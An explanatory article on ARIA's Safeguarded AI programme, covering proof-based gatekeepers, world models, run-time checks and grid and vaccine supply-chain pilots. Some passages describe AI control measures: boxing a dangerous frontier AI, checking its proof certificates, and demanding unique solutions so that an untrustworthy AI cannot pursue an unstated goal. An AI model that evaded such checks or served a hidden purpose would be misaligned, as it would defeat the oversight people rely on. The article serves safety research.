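# From single domains to the wider economy: how ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme expected AI gatekeepers to spread

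## What is an AI gatekeeper, and what did ARIA set out to build?

Safeguarded AI is a British research programme on using mathematical proof as a safety measure for artificial intelligence. It funds tools for proving, before an AI system takes charge of something like a power grid, that the system will stay within agreed limits. The programme's money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of risky, ambitious science. Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency* (2023) reported the agency's formal creation with £800 million. The programme has £59 million, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

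David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", was the first programme director and wrote the founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). He proposed using powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets people deploy an AI, or lets the AI take a particular action, only after a proof that the AI or action meets a safety specification. ARIA would demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow setting, such as grid balancing or supply chains, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped this would lead to a scientific consensus, and eventually to a worldwide agreement to use superhuman AI only through gatekeepers.

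Dalrymple divided the work into three areas: tooling (which he called scaffolding), machine learning and applications. ARIA usually appoints its directors for three years, a limit that its *Term-limited by design* (2026) defends as a source of urgency. By April 2026 he had handed over to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape the programme from the start, and he stays on as technical adviser. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann kept the tooling and applications, dropped the machine learning area and stopped relying on the worldwide agreement.

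### How the workflow runs

A hypothetical battery on the British grid can deliver 100 megawatts and store 100 megawatt-hours. Its owner wants an AI to decide, second by second, when it charges and discharges.

People and AI systems begin by writing a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the part of the world the AI will affect. For the battery, it would include equations for how the stored charge runs down, how the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz when supply falls short of demand, and how often large generators fail without warning. Dalrymple wanted AI systems of roughly human ability to draft such equations from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with specialists. Human auditors then review every change in a version-control system, like those used for software, because all the later proofs assume the model is correct.

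The same teams write the safety specification, a formal statement of what must not happen, usually with an upper limit on its probability. Under the thesis, the people affected have a say in how much risk is acceptable. The battery's specification might require that, on any given day, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the battery pulls grid frequency below 49.5 hertz when the frequency would have stayed above that level with the battery idle. *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, written by Dyke for the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, gives 49.5 hertz as the lower statutory limit and 48.8 hertz as the level at which customers could lose supply.

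Engineers then build the AI that will do the job. They start from a frontier model, one of the most capable general systems available, and fine-tune, prune or compress it into a neural network that performs well and is suited to proof. This network may be far better than any human at its task. Another AI then searches for a proof certificate, which is evidence that the network meets the specification when placed inside the world model. If the search fails, it may turn up a situation in which the network breaks the specification, and engineers can add that case and resume training. Finally, a checker accepts or rejects the certificate, and engineers deploy the network only if it passes. The checker is a small program, simple enough for people to have formally verified it.

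A certificate can be very hard to find but easy to check. Few people can quickly name the two primes whose product is 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. This asymmetry lets the plan use untrusted AI to search for proofs. An unreliable AI can waste time, but a sound checker will reject any false proof it produces. People still have to trust the world model, the specification and the checker.

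Dalrymple (2024) was unsure whether full proofs would be feasible, so in a revised *Safeguarded AI* he also accepted a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a randomised calculation that provably converges on the right answer as computing effort grows.

### What the guarantee promises

The first thesis states the condition for deployment in one line:

∀C ∈ I, E[trajectory is unsafe] ≤ p%

Here I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, C is any one of them, and a trajectory is the course of events once the AI starts work. E stands for expected value. Since a trajectory counts as 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, its expected value is the probability that it is unsafe. The formula therefore means that, for every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p per cent. The word "every" matters most, because the limit has to hold even for a disastrous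 starting condition that an average could hide, such as an almost empty battery on the hottest evening of the year.

Dalrymple also gives an example of a specification. Slightly simplified, it reads:

E over ω [someone is harmed under (AI controller, ω) and unharmed under (do nothing, ω)] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one way that all the unknowns, such as the weather, equipment faults and other people's actions, could turn out. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. A case counts against the AI if at least one person who is harmed in the first run is unharmed in the second. The total probability of such cases must be below 1 in 10,000.

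So the AI isn't blamed for harm that a storm would have caused anyway. Preventing harm doesn't offset causing it, so a controller that averts a blackout but injures one engineer has still failed in that case. A controller that never does anything passes perfectly, which is why the thesis calls for specifications of task success as well as safety.

The 1 in 10,000 limit means little without a stated period. If it applied to each day, a battery that only just met it would cause harm about once every 27 years. A thousand such batteries, each with the same certificate, would together cause harm about once every ten days.

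All of this holds only as far as the world model is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the wider family of methods to which gatekeepers belong, shows that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the battery's AI makes one decision a second and the chance of model error is one in a million each time, the guaranteed probability of safety over a day of 86,400 decisions falls to about 92 per cent. That leaves a possible risk of about 8 per cent from model error, far more than the proved limit of 1 in 10,000.

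Grid engineers already depend on models in this way. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) estimated that, under its recommended policy, grid frequency would be likely to fall to 48.8 hertz once in 30 years and to 49.2 hertz once in 23 years. A year earlier, the estimate for 49.2 hertz was once in 29 years. It worsened mainly because NESO raised its model's estimate of how often several failures coincide. These figures come from running a model, without formal proof, and the outside review of the report did not validate the model's code. A gatekeeper would replace NESO's calculation with a proof, but the proven figure would still change whenever someone corrected the model.

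### Proof compared with testing

AI companies mostly decide whether to release a model by testing it. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple grants that these methods bring some benefit. He objects that although one unsafe answer establishes that a problem exists, many safe answers reveal little about how the model would respond to questions nobody asked. Users can also build a released model into other software that calls it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than testers can cover. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users got round within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

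The same paper says that testing can still produce a number. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one in a million miles. That inference no longer holds if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Both methods therefore depend on assumptions about the world. Testers assume that real use will resemble the tests. Building a world model requires engineers to write their assumptions down, which is an advantage because others can then dispute them, though the assumptions may still be false.

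### Checking once, or checking every action

A gatekeeper can do its work before deployment, while the AI is running, or both. The battery shows the difference.

Suppose the battery must never run out of charge at full output, because the grid would then lose 100 megawatts at once. The grid could absorb that loss on most days, but it had less spare capacity in the heatwave of June 2026, when, by Dyke's account, frequency fell as low as 49.66 hertz. The engineers therefore require the battery to always hold enough energy to reduce its output smoothly to zero, which takes ten minutes from 100 megawatts. That uses about 8.3 megawatt-hours (an average of 50 megawatts for a sixth of an hour), and less from a lower output.

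Checking this before deployment requires a proof that covers every situation the network could meet. The certificate might show that the battery starts with the necessary reserve, and that no command the network can give, at any level of charge, price or frequency, will reduce that reserve. The owner can then switch the network on without checking each command. Such a proof is difficult because the number of cases can grow exponentially, as Dalrymple acknowledges in the revised thesis.

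A run-time check covers only the current situation. The thesis's example pairs the AI with a backup controller whose only goal is to return the system to safety. Before each action, a verifier must show that the backup would very probably still be able to do this afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. The switch is safe because the previous check showed that the backup could very probably recover from the current state.

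The battery's run-time check is a subtraction. If the AI requests full output with 8.40 megawatt-hours left, one more second would leave 8.37, so the verifier allows the command. Two seconds later, the same request would leave 8.32, so the verifier refuses it and the backup starts the ten-minute descent with just enough charge to finish.

The thesis takes this design from *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), which proved that the system stays safe whatever the main controller does, provided it starts with a safe plan and the checker is correct. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered simulated F-16 fighters across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the checks, but 15 crossed with them while keeping 1,500 feet apart. Simpler related designs exist in aviation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical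 Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground and has a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup.

Run-time checking works only if the verifier is fast and the system has a safe state to retreat to, as when a car pulls over or a drone lands. A checker can also be safe but useless, since one that refuses every new command never lets anything go wrong, as Mehmood and colleagues note. Both of ARIA's theses include run-time checks. Ammann describes automated systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, in which a certificate covers the behaviour of the whole. Dalrymple wanted monitoring even for a network with a complete proof, so that operators would notice when incoming data no longer fitted the world model.

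### Two ways to measure how far gatekeepers spread

The reach of gatekeepers can look large or small depending on which of two shares is measured. The share of AI use gated is the fraction of what powerful AI does that passes through a gatekeeper. The share of the economy gated is the fraction of all economic activity that gated AI runs.

If powerful AI runs only a country's grid batteries, always behind gatekeepers, and the batteries account for 0.1 per cent of the economy, then 100 per cent of AI use is gated but only 0.1 per cent of the economy is. If AI then spreads until it runs 60 per cent of the economy, with a third of that activity behind gatekeepers, the gated share of AI use falls to 33 per cent while the gated share of the economy rises to 20 per cent. When AI use is measured by the value of the activity it runs, the gated share of the economy equals the gated share of AI use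 multiplied by the share of the economy that AI runs.

The agreement Dalrymple hoped for concerned the first measure. Full compliance would have put all use of superhuman AI behind gatekeepers, regardless of how much of the economy that AI came to run. Neither thesis includes a target for the second measure.

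## Why start with power grids and supply chains?

In August 2024 Dalrymple invited companies and researchers to apply for funding to develop the first applications. He wanted them to show that AI with safety guarantees has economic value beyond what ordinary AI offers, contrary to a common claim. That meant finding industries where AI could save a great deal of money but operators didn't trust it enough to use it. His most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using a gated system in its daily work by 2028.

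### The seven criteria

Dalrymple expected a suitable early application to meet seven criteria. The table pairs each one with invented examples.

| Criterion | What the application needs | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable | Small and large versions of the same problem | Routing five delivery vans, then 5,000 | Choosing the site of a country's only nuclear waste store |
| Known in principle | Settled science and quantities that people can measure | Heat flow in a chemical reactor | Predicting which compounds will slow Alzheimer's disease |
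| Predictable in principle | Forecasts that survive small errors in the starting measurements | Train arrivals over the next hour | The weather on a given day three months ahead |
| In need of high trust | Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI | Controlling an insulin pump | Suggesting names for a café |
| Free of unmanaged bias | Unbiased data, or a plan for dealing with bias | Adjusting water pressure from sensor readings | Screening job applicants by copying past hiring decisions |
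| Valuable at large scale | Billions of pounds from successful deployment | Scheduling a national railway | Heating one town's swimming pool |
| Served by a baseline | An existing method to compare with | Bus routes that human planners draw up | Running the first base on Mars |

Every proof a gatekeeper uses depends on its world model, so engineers have nothing reliable to prove things against in a field with unsettled science. Dalrymple wanted problems that were hard because they had "a lot of moving parts" or, as a second choice, because they took too long to compute. Scalability mattered because the teams building the proof tools needed easy problems first and harder ones later. The applications teams were to supply both as tests for the whole programme.

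The candidate domains included energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains, medical devices, bioreactors, clinical trials, epidemiology, construction schedules, chemical plants, water systems, aircraft, robots that work around people, and personalised teaching. Some entries, such as weather prediction and long-term research planning, fit the criteria poorly. Weather is the standard example of a system that is sensitive to its starting conditions, and long-term research planning depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Dalrymple described the listed domains as areas under exploration and left the final choice until he had seen the applications.

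### Why verified software stayed out

Dalrymple chose not to fund software in this round, although he considered it highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper because engineers don't need to build a separate model of the world. The rules of the programming language determine what a program does, regardless of the weather or how customers behave. To prove that a sorting program works, for example, engineers have to show that its output contains the same items as its input, in the right order.

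He objected that the case for software was too easy to make. ARIA's mission is to change people's minds about what is possible or valuable, and he thought the AI community already believed verified software was both. A gatekeeper for a power grid or a medicine factory would be more surprising. He invited software verification specialists to get in touch about physical systems that their methods couldn't quite handle yet, and planned a separate call for them. ARIA reversed this priority in 2026, when it shifted the applications area towards cybersecurity.

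### Grid balancing

Balancing a grid means matching electricity supply to demand from second to second without overloading the wires. The task is easy to scale up because engineers can start with ten devices on a small local network and work up to thousands on a larger one.

The physics is also well known. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) note that system operators have used established mathematical models of the grid for decades. The difficulty comes from the number of devices. In *ARIA SAGEflex*, the web page of a project in the programme's first phase, PSAL Oxford expects Britain to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, too many for one central computer to direct.

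Grids are predictable in normal operation, when a small error in measuring demand leads to a small error in the predicted frequency. They are much less predictable during a cascade, when one failure sets off others. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, cites the outage that spread across Spain and Portugal in April 2025 and caused at least eight deaths. Once a cascade begins, a protective switch that opens slightly earlier or later could change which regions lose power. A world model is therefore more useful for preventing a cascade than for predicting how one will unfold.

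The industry's limited use of AI control shows the need for trust. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, another page about the same project, despite years of research, the lack of safety guarantees has stopped system operators and energy companies from adopting AI that coordinates home devices.

Bias is a smaller worry here than in hiring or lending, because the main data are meter readings, prices and temperatures. It could still arise when a controller has to choose whose heating to turn down. The study by Zhou and colleagues does not cover how to share profits fairly between homes.

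Current grid operations also provide a clear baseline. Dalrymple describes "spinning reserves", power stations that run below full output so they can respond at once when supply falls short. Automatic systems follow fixed rules, such as sounding an alarm above a set temperature, while people in control rooms make the harder decisions. Because operators can't tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, they keep large safety margins, which waste some renewable energy.

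### How much could better balancing save?

The remaining criterion is value, and the usual evidence for it is the cost of balancing the grid. pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain* reports that NESO's total was £2.7 billion in the 2024–25 financial year and could reach £8 billion in 2030. Dalrymple put the annual cost at over £3 billion. NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) recorded £302 million, about 9 per cent above the benchmark, for a month that included a record-breaking heatwave. At that rate, a full year would cost £3.6 billion.

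A better controller could save only part of this. About £1.7 billion of the 2024–25 bill came from thermal constraints, which are limits on how much power a line can carry before it overheats. When Scottish wind farms produce more than the lines to the south can carry, NESO pays some of them to turn down and pays generators elsewhere to turn up. The main remedy is to build more lines.

Everything else cost about £1 billion that year. NESO's *Monthly Balancing Costs Report* (2026) shows that in May NESO spent £34 million on keeping voltage within limits and £61.5 million on items unrelated to network constraints, including reserve power. At that rate, the two would total about £1.1 billion a year, and even an excellent controller would save only a fraction of that.

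So balancing meets the "billions" test only if AI also eases congestion, for example by charging batteries north of a bottleneck on windy days, or if savings elsewhere count. PSAL Oxford cites an estimate from an International Energy Agency initiative that flexible devices could save $270 billion on strengthening networks by 2040, but that figure is global.

### Supply chains, and a task that fails

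Medicine supply chains meet most of the criteria, though with more reservations. A team can begin with one product at one site and add others later. Planners' existing spreadsheets, planning software and safety stocks provide a baseline. The sums involved are also large. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, by HASH, a software start-up in the programme, cites an estimate that the drug industry loses over $35 billion a year worldwide when products get too hot or too cold.

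The science is familiar, but much of the practical knowledge exists only in people's heads. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with two of HASH's leaders, founder and chief executive Dei Vilkinsons says that what looks like a ten-step process may really have 50 steps and 20 branches. A model can handle uncertain demand and delivery times by giving them probabilities, but this works less well for factory plans that look ten years ahead. Bias has to be actively managed, because a plan that is efficient overall could repeatedly leave one region or group of patients short.

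Vilkinsons also explains the need for trust. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time is acceptable in a sales tool, where one wrong name in a hundred is only embarrassing, but not where its errors leave a hospital without a drug.

An AI that writes sales emails shows why high value alone did not make an application a suitable starting point. It scales from ten customers to ten million, it could be worth billions across the economy, and companies can compare its results with those of human sales staff. But it fails the trust criterion, because businesses can use it without a guarantee. It also fails on known science, because no accepted model predicts what will persuade a particular buyer, whose response may depend on details that nobody recorded. A language model trained on internet text might also treat some groups of customers worse than others, so the company would need a plan for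 bias. Vilkinsons uses the example only to make his point about accuracy, but the other failures follow from Dalrymple's wording.

### What the first phase paid for

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten teams, whose work was to finish by the end of March 2026. Some of the money was for product developers and some for organisations that might become their customers. The final number of teams is hard to confirm because ARIA's project page, as of June 2026, named the theory teams but none of the applications teams.

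Dalrymple asked the pilot teams for test problems of increasing difficulty, data or simulators, safety requirements, ways to measure performance and a believable route to deployment, but not for a working gatekeeper. Teams had to write their models by hand or find existing ones, because the programme's AI tools were not ready. A second phase, with a little over £8 million for two to four teams, was to turn the best pilots into a proof of concept and then a deployable product.

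### SAGEflex: home devices on a local grid

SAGEflex, short for Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility, brought together Thomas Morstyn's power systems laboratory and Jakob Foerster's AI laboratory, both at Oxford. The team set out to create test problems, build software for training and comparing controllers, and then extend that software to the gatekeeper workflow.

Its main technical result is GradMAP, the method in the paper by Zhou and colleagues. Each simulated home has one device, which a small neural network controls. Every 15 minutes the neural network takes in eight numbers, including the time, electricity prices, the outdoor temperature and the voltage at the home's connection, and then sets the device's power. The neural networks are trained beforehand to coordinate without exchanging messages, in a simulation that solves the power-flow equations for the local grid.

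In simplified form, training tries to minimise:

operating cost + λ × size of the violations

The violations include voltages outside the permitted range and batteries that end the day with too little charge. The symbol λ is a penalty weight, which the algorithm raises while violations persist. The simulation also calculates how a small change in each device's power would affect the voltages, so the networks don't have to learn this by trial and error. That calculation is slow, so GradMAP reuses each result for 80 small updates and penalises the networks for moving too far from the behaviour the result applies to. Training 1,000 networks took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than a comparable method that repeats the calculation at every update.

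The largest test had 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. It included no electric vehicles, although Zhou and colleagues expect the method to extend to them easily. Over 31 days of January data held out from training, running costs were about 12 per cent lower than under a naive baseline, in which batteries sat idle, heat pumps held a fixed temperature and generators ran at full power. Real energy companies do better than this baseline, so the saving over current practice would probably be smaller.

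The voltage results matter more for a gatekeeper. The permitted range was 95 to 105 per cent of normal voltage. On one test day, the voltage peaked at 108.6 per cent with networks trained without the voltage penalty. With the penalty, the peak fell to just under 106 per cent, while the day's cost rose by 6 per cent, from $4,452 to $4,724.

That is a large improvement, but the result still exceeds the limit. A gatekeeper that enforced 105 per cent at all times would have to reject these networks, because no valid certificate could show that they comply. SAGEflex has a detailed world model and clear limits that could become a safety specification, but it lacks a controller proven to meet those limits.

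The design makes it difficult to catch the remaining violations with a run-time check. The voltage at one home depends on what its neighbours are doing, and each network receives only its own measurements. A local verifier would have to assume the worst case at every other home, so it might block many harmless actions. A central verifier would need the constant communication that the design avoids.

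PSAL Oxford lists one other main output, a study of data centres that help steady the grid. When the grid's frequency drops, an AI controller limits how much power the centre's processors draw. According to *GridFlexDC*, an Oxford University Innovation page offering similar technology for licensing, the service requires a response in less than a second, but Britain called on less than 1 per cent of such capacity in 2024. A data centre could therefore sell the service with little interruption to its work.

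### SAILS: medicines that must arrive cold and on time

HASH led SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) with the University of Oxford. In 2025 the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 drug companies and related firms. It built a library of supply-chain processes, translated them into mathematical models and generated synthetic data, so developers could test ideas without companies' confidential records.

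The resulting report describes six uses for AI: keeping shipments at the right temperature, moving a drug recipe from the laboratory to the factory, managing suppliers, scheduling production, planning capacity years ahead, and responding to sudden shortages.

The temperature case shows most clearly what a gatekeeper would do. Suppose a vaccine that must stay between 2°C and 8°C is delayed on a hot day and its container is slowly warming. The AI can let the lorry continue, send it by another route, pause it at a cold store or dispatch replacement stock. Its world model would cover the batch's temperature history, the weather, likely journey times, how quickly the vaccine degrades and where spare doses are. The AI would look for the option with the least waste, delay and cost. The safety specification would forbid some options however cheap they were, such as delivering a batch that has failed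 or still needs a quality check.

In a notebook published by Ink & Switch, Vilkinsons describes how HASH builds such models. HASH uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A token might stand for a batch of vaccine, and the places for a factory, a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. In HASH's version, each token also carries quantities, such as temperature and remaining shelf life, that change continuously and partly at random. Engineers can run the net as a simulation, or analyse it to check whether a batch could ever reach a forbidden place.

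Some of HASH's proposed safety rules are much closer to a formal specification than others. A computer can check that no failed batch leaves quarantine. The rule for managing suppliers, that quality issues "are not left unaddressed", is harder to check until someone defines an issue and sets a deadline for dealing with it. For long-range planning, HASH accepts that uncertainty grows with time and that the system can offer only probabilities under stated assumptions.

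The interviews also showed that the industry is far from handing decisions to AI. Some companies were working towards highly autonomous supply chains, while others used AI only to draft minutes or summarise documents. Most people did not want full automation soon. They wanted to approve or change an AI's decisions, and when they could not see its reasoning, they often repeated the analysis by hand.

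HASH therefore proposes a gradual route. A company first joins up its data, writes down how it makes decisions, and adds monitoring and then prediction. AI then recommends actions for people to approve, and automatic action comes last. Each early step has some value of its own, but a gatekeeper has little to do until the AI starts proposing actions.

Missing data was the most consistent obstacle. Some factory machines store their records only locally, suppliers may refuse to share theirs, and companies rarely record why an expert made a choice. A world model built without this information would miss exceptions that experts deal with every day.

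SAILS has published no measured savings from a gated system. The large sums in its report are third-party estimates of what the industry loses or could gain. HASH planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026 to test whether the most promising ideas were feasible and safe. In May 2026 HASH said it still hoped to add proofs of safety to its platform, and a month later Vilkinsons named real-world use as a goal for the following year.

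### No gatekeeper in daily use

Dalrymple's 2025 article mentions two other projects. Researchers at the drug company AstraZeneca were developing a mathematical framework for simulating the manufacture of biological medicines, and Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials, was working on better trial designs. He gave no results for either, and said much work remained before such systems could run critical infrastructure.

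No first-phase project is known to have put a gatekeeper into operational use. The second phase was meant to produce deployable systems, but ARIA cancelled its planned call for physical applications. It let the existing pilots finish and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

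## How was one working system supposed to lead to many?

A gatekeeper on one part of one country's grid would not affect most uses of AI. To reach other uses, Dalrymple relied on a general method for producing specialised products. The first thesis presents the gatekeeper workflow as a "universal solution" for many valuable applications, and in 2025 Dalrymple asked tool builders for software that could handle any task people can describe formally.

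Each system made this way would be narrow. A battery controller, for example, could not route lorries or answer questions. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple asked for "general-purpose methods to train special-purpose policies", where a policy is the rule an AI uses to choose its actions. Each guarantee would also be narrow, covering one task over a fixed period.

ARIA planned to pay for the shared tools and a few demonstrations. Dalrymple expected these to prompt further research that would repeat the results in other industries and countries.

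### A secure factory for narrow AI

By June 2025 Dalrymple was describing a "secure production facility". Frontier AI would stay inside, and only narrower applications would leave, each with a mathematical guarantee for its particular use. Similarly, a chemical plant may use a toxic gas to make a harmless plastic and ship only the plastic.

Two months earlier, Dalrymple had described how this would work. Specialists and their AI assistants would first write the world model and specification. A much more capable AI, too dangerous to release, would then produce the controller and its proof certificate. This AI would run in a "box", a computer system sealed off from the outside world, and a controller could leave the box only if its certificate passed the checker.

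The certificate was meant to show that the solution was unique as well as correct. This was probably to prevent an untrustworthy AI from choosing, among many controllers that would pass, the one that best served some purpose nobody had thought to forbid. Most control problems have many acceptable solutions, so engineers would need a strict tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the one with the lowest cost.

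The facility's AI was meant to help with models, proofs and training in any domain. It would also have to draw consistent conclusions from a world model, even when exact calculation would take too long.

AI companies mostly sell direct access to the general model instead. On its programme page, ARIA contrasts this "chat API" with the "deployment API" it had hoped to demonstrate. (An API is the interface through which one piece of software uses another.) A grid operator using a deployment API would order a finished controller without interacting directly with the AI that designed it.

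### What a new domain takes

Adding a domain takes six steps. The table shows how much engineers could carry over from an earlier domain, based on an interpretation of ARIA's theses and funding calls.

| Step | Can be reused | Starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Modelling language, version control, AI modelling assistants | Equations, measurements and specialists' knowledge |
| Safety specification | General forms, such as comparing harm with what happens if the AI does nothing | What counts as harm, and how much risk is acceptable |
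| Training and proof | Training methods, proof search, checker | The controller, its backup and its certificate |
| Go/no-go decision | Procedures for deliberation | The people affected, and their decision |
| Deployment | Software that packages a verified network | Equipment, staff, contracts and regulators' approval |
| Monitoring | Software that compares incoming data with the model | Sensors, alarm levels and people to respond |

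Suppose the hypothetical grid battery is already running behind a gatekeeper, and a vaccine distributor wants one for its lorries. The vaccine must not get warmer than 8°C. A container starts at 5°C on a day when the air outside is 32°C, and its temperature after t hours without cooling is:

T = 32 − 27e^(−t/40)

It reaches 8°C after about 4 hours 43 minutes. The battery's model contains none of this, so engineers have to measure how well the container is insulated (the 40 in the formula), find out how long journeys take and map the cold stores. They also need a new specification, perhaps that the chance of delivering a dose that has been too warm is less than 1 in 10,000 on any journey.

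The earlier work helps most with the proof. The lorry must always have enough time left to reach a cold store, just as the battery always had to hold enough energy to reduce its output smoothly to zero. Suppose the nearest cold store is at most three hours away, the road ahead is closed, and the AI proposes waiting an hour for the road to reopen. That would leave 3 hours 43 minutes, so the verifier allows it. A second hour would leave only 2 hours 43 minutes, so the verifier refuses and the backup sends the lorry to the cold store.

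Both proofs have the same form, so engineers can keep the checker and the structure of the argument and put in new quantities.

The go/no-go decision has to start again, because patients, hospitals and the medicines regulator have different concerns from electricity customers. Diverting a lorry protects the vaccine but may leave a clinic without doses that day. Deployment requires sensors in the containers and drivers who will follow the instructions. Once the system is running, the monitor compares temperature readings with the formula's prediction, which is 5.7°C after one hour. A reading of 7°C would suggest a broken seal, in which case the certificate would no longer apply.

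The second gatekeeper can therefore reuse much of the software and mathematics, but much less of the work that depends on knowing the industry. A third, for another vaccine with a different temperature limit, could reuse most of the lorry model. This suggests that gatekeepers would spread faster within an industry than between industries, because a new industry needs more new models and proofs.

### A shared language for models

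Different fields use different kinds of mathematics. Engineers often describe physical systems with differential equations, and HASH describes supply chains with Petri nets. An epidemiologist might use a Markov process, in which people move at random between states such as healthy and infected. In the first thesis, Dalrymple lists all three among the modelling languages he wanted to unify.

He wanted a general framework, which he called a meta-ontology, in which specialists could write their own catalogues of things in the world. He did not want programmers to write a single catalogue of everything, which he thought would never be complete. Differential equations are an existing example of such a framework, since they can describe both a warming container and an orbiting planet.

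A common framework would also let specialists connect models from different fields. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown changes electricity demand, and vaccine research changes the course of the epidemic. In a joined model, news of a delayed vaccine could raise the forecast number of infections, make a lockdown more likely and change the electricity demand that a grid controller must prepare for. A separate grid model based on ordinary years would miss these effects.

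The language also had to express both Bayesian uncertainty, where a model gives each possibility a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where a model specifies only what could happen because nobody can justify a probability.

The difference can decide whether a controller passes. Take the battery's daily limit of 1 in 10,000 for causing a dangerous drop in frequency, and suppose the actual figure is 1 in 50,000 on an ordinary day and 1 in 1,000 during a lockdown. If the epidemic model gives a 5 per cent chance of a lockdown on the day in question, the overall probability is:

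0.95 × 1/50,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 0.000069

That is about 1 in 14,500, so the controller passes. If nobody can justify the 5 per cent, the limit must also hold in a lockdown, and the controller fails.

In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects on this language, 15 active and seven closed. Together they are meant to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Ammann kept this goal in the second thesis. She compares its most ambitious form to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases, which organisations of every kind now use for their records.

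### How far one gatekeeper could see

A gatekeeper can only prevent harms that appear in its world model. If the battery's gatekeeper has a model of the grid alone, it can check frequency but not whether a command would spoil vaccines. If engineers join that model to a model of the vaccine cold stores, the specification can include spoiled doses as a harm, and the gatekeeper can block a command that might cut off a store's power.

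It would still control only the battery, and another AI could route the vaccine lorries with no gatekeeper. Joining models therefore lets each gatekeeper prevent a wider range of harms, but it does not by itself increase the share of AI use that is gated.

Linking the models also spreads mistakes. Once the battery's certificate depends on the epidemic model, an error about lockdowns can invalidate a proof about electricity. Engineers would have to recheck the certificate whenever epidemiologists revised the relevant part of their model.

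Proving everything about one enormous model would be impractical, so the first thesis concerns whether people could build a proof for a whole system from proofs for its parts. Each part's proof would state what it assumes and what it guarantees. For example, the cold store's proof might assume that power cuts last no more than two hours, and the grid's proof might guarantee this. People could then combine the two proofs without analysing every lorry and power line at once.

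The danger is circular reasoning. The grid's proof may rely on the cold store reducing its demand when asked, while the cold store's guarantee that it will do so holds only if the grid is reliable. Neither guarantee then has independent support. Dalrymple left this as an open research question. The reading list in Ammann's thesis includes a 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two of the programme's theorists, on combining one type of stability certificate by this kind of reasoning.

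### The planned £18 million organisation

One non-profit organisation was to build the AI for the production facility. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) invited AI laboratories, infrastructure companies and individuals to help create the organisation. ARIA would make a single award of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, for 2026 and 2027.

ARIA put the work in one secure place because of the risk of misuse. A method for making an AI reliably follow any specification would also work for a harmful one. An attacker could replace "keep the grid stable" with "keep the grid down" and reuse many of the same tools. Staff would therefore work under strict security to stop trained models and research ideas from leaking.

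Dalrymple required the organisation to be based in Britain, with a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not run it themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit with its own board. He did not expect them to meet the standards for governance and security otherwise. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders.

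The page limits in the application form suggest the priorities. Applicants had up to 10 pages for technical plans and up to 40 for questions about the organisation, such as how to prevent a later restructuring from separating the technology from its mission. Dalrymple set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and warned that he might choose none of them.

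The timetable for the whole programme was tight:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The non-profit approves the requirements for the software tools |
| July 2026 | ARIA cuts the applications to between two and four areas |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over the full modelling language |
| August–September 2027 | The software teams finish the tools and the non-profit takes over their maintenance |
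| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or real pilot deployments |

The finished tools were due only three or four months before the finished products, so the applications teams would have had to do most of their work with prototypes. Even if everything had gone to plan, the programme would have ended with gatekeepers in at most four areas. Any wider spread would have depended on what other people did afterwards.

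ARIA cancelled the award in late 2025, before choosing a recipient (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). That left the tools as the main shared product, for use with whatever frontier models companies release.

### The sociotechnical gate

A proof can show that a controller meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but not whether that limit is acceptable. In the first thesis, affected groups would make that judgement through a "sociotechnical gate", a set of procedures for discussing the risks and agreeing on specifications. They would also decide whether to allow each new deployment, release or publication. Dalrymple wanted them to use the proved limits to judge whether the expected benefits exceeded the risks.

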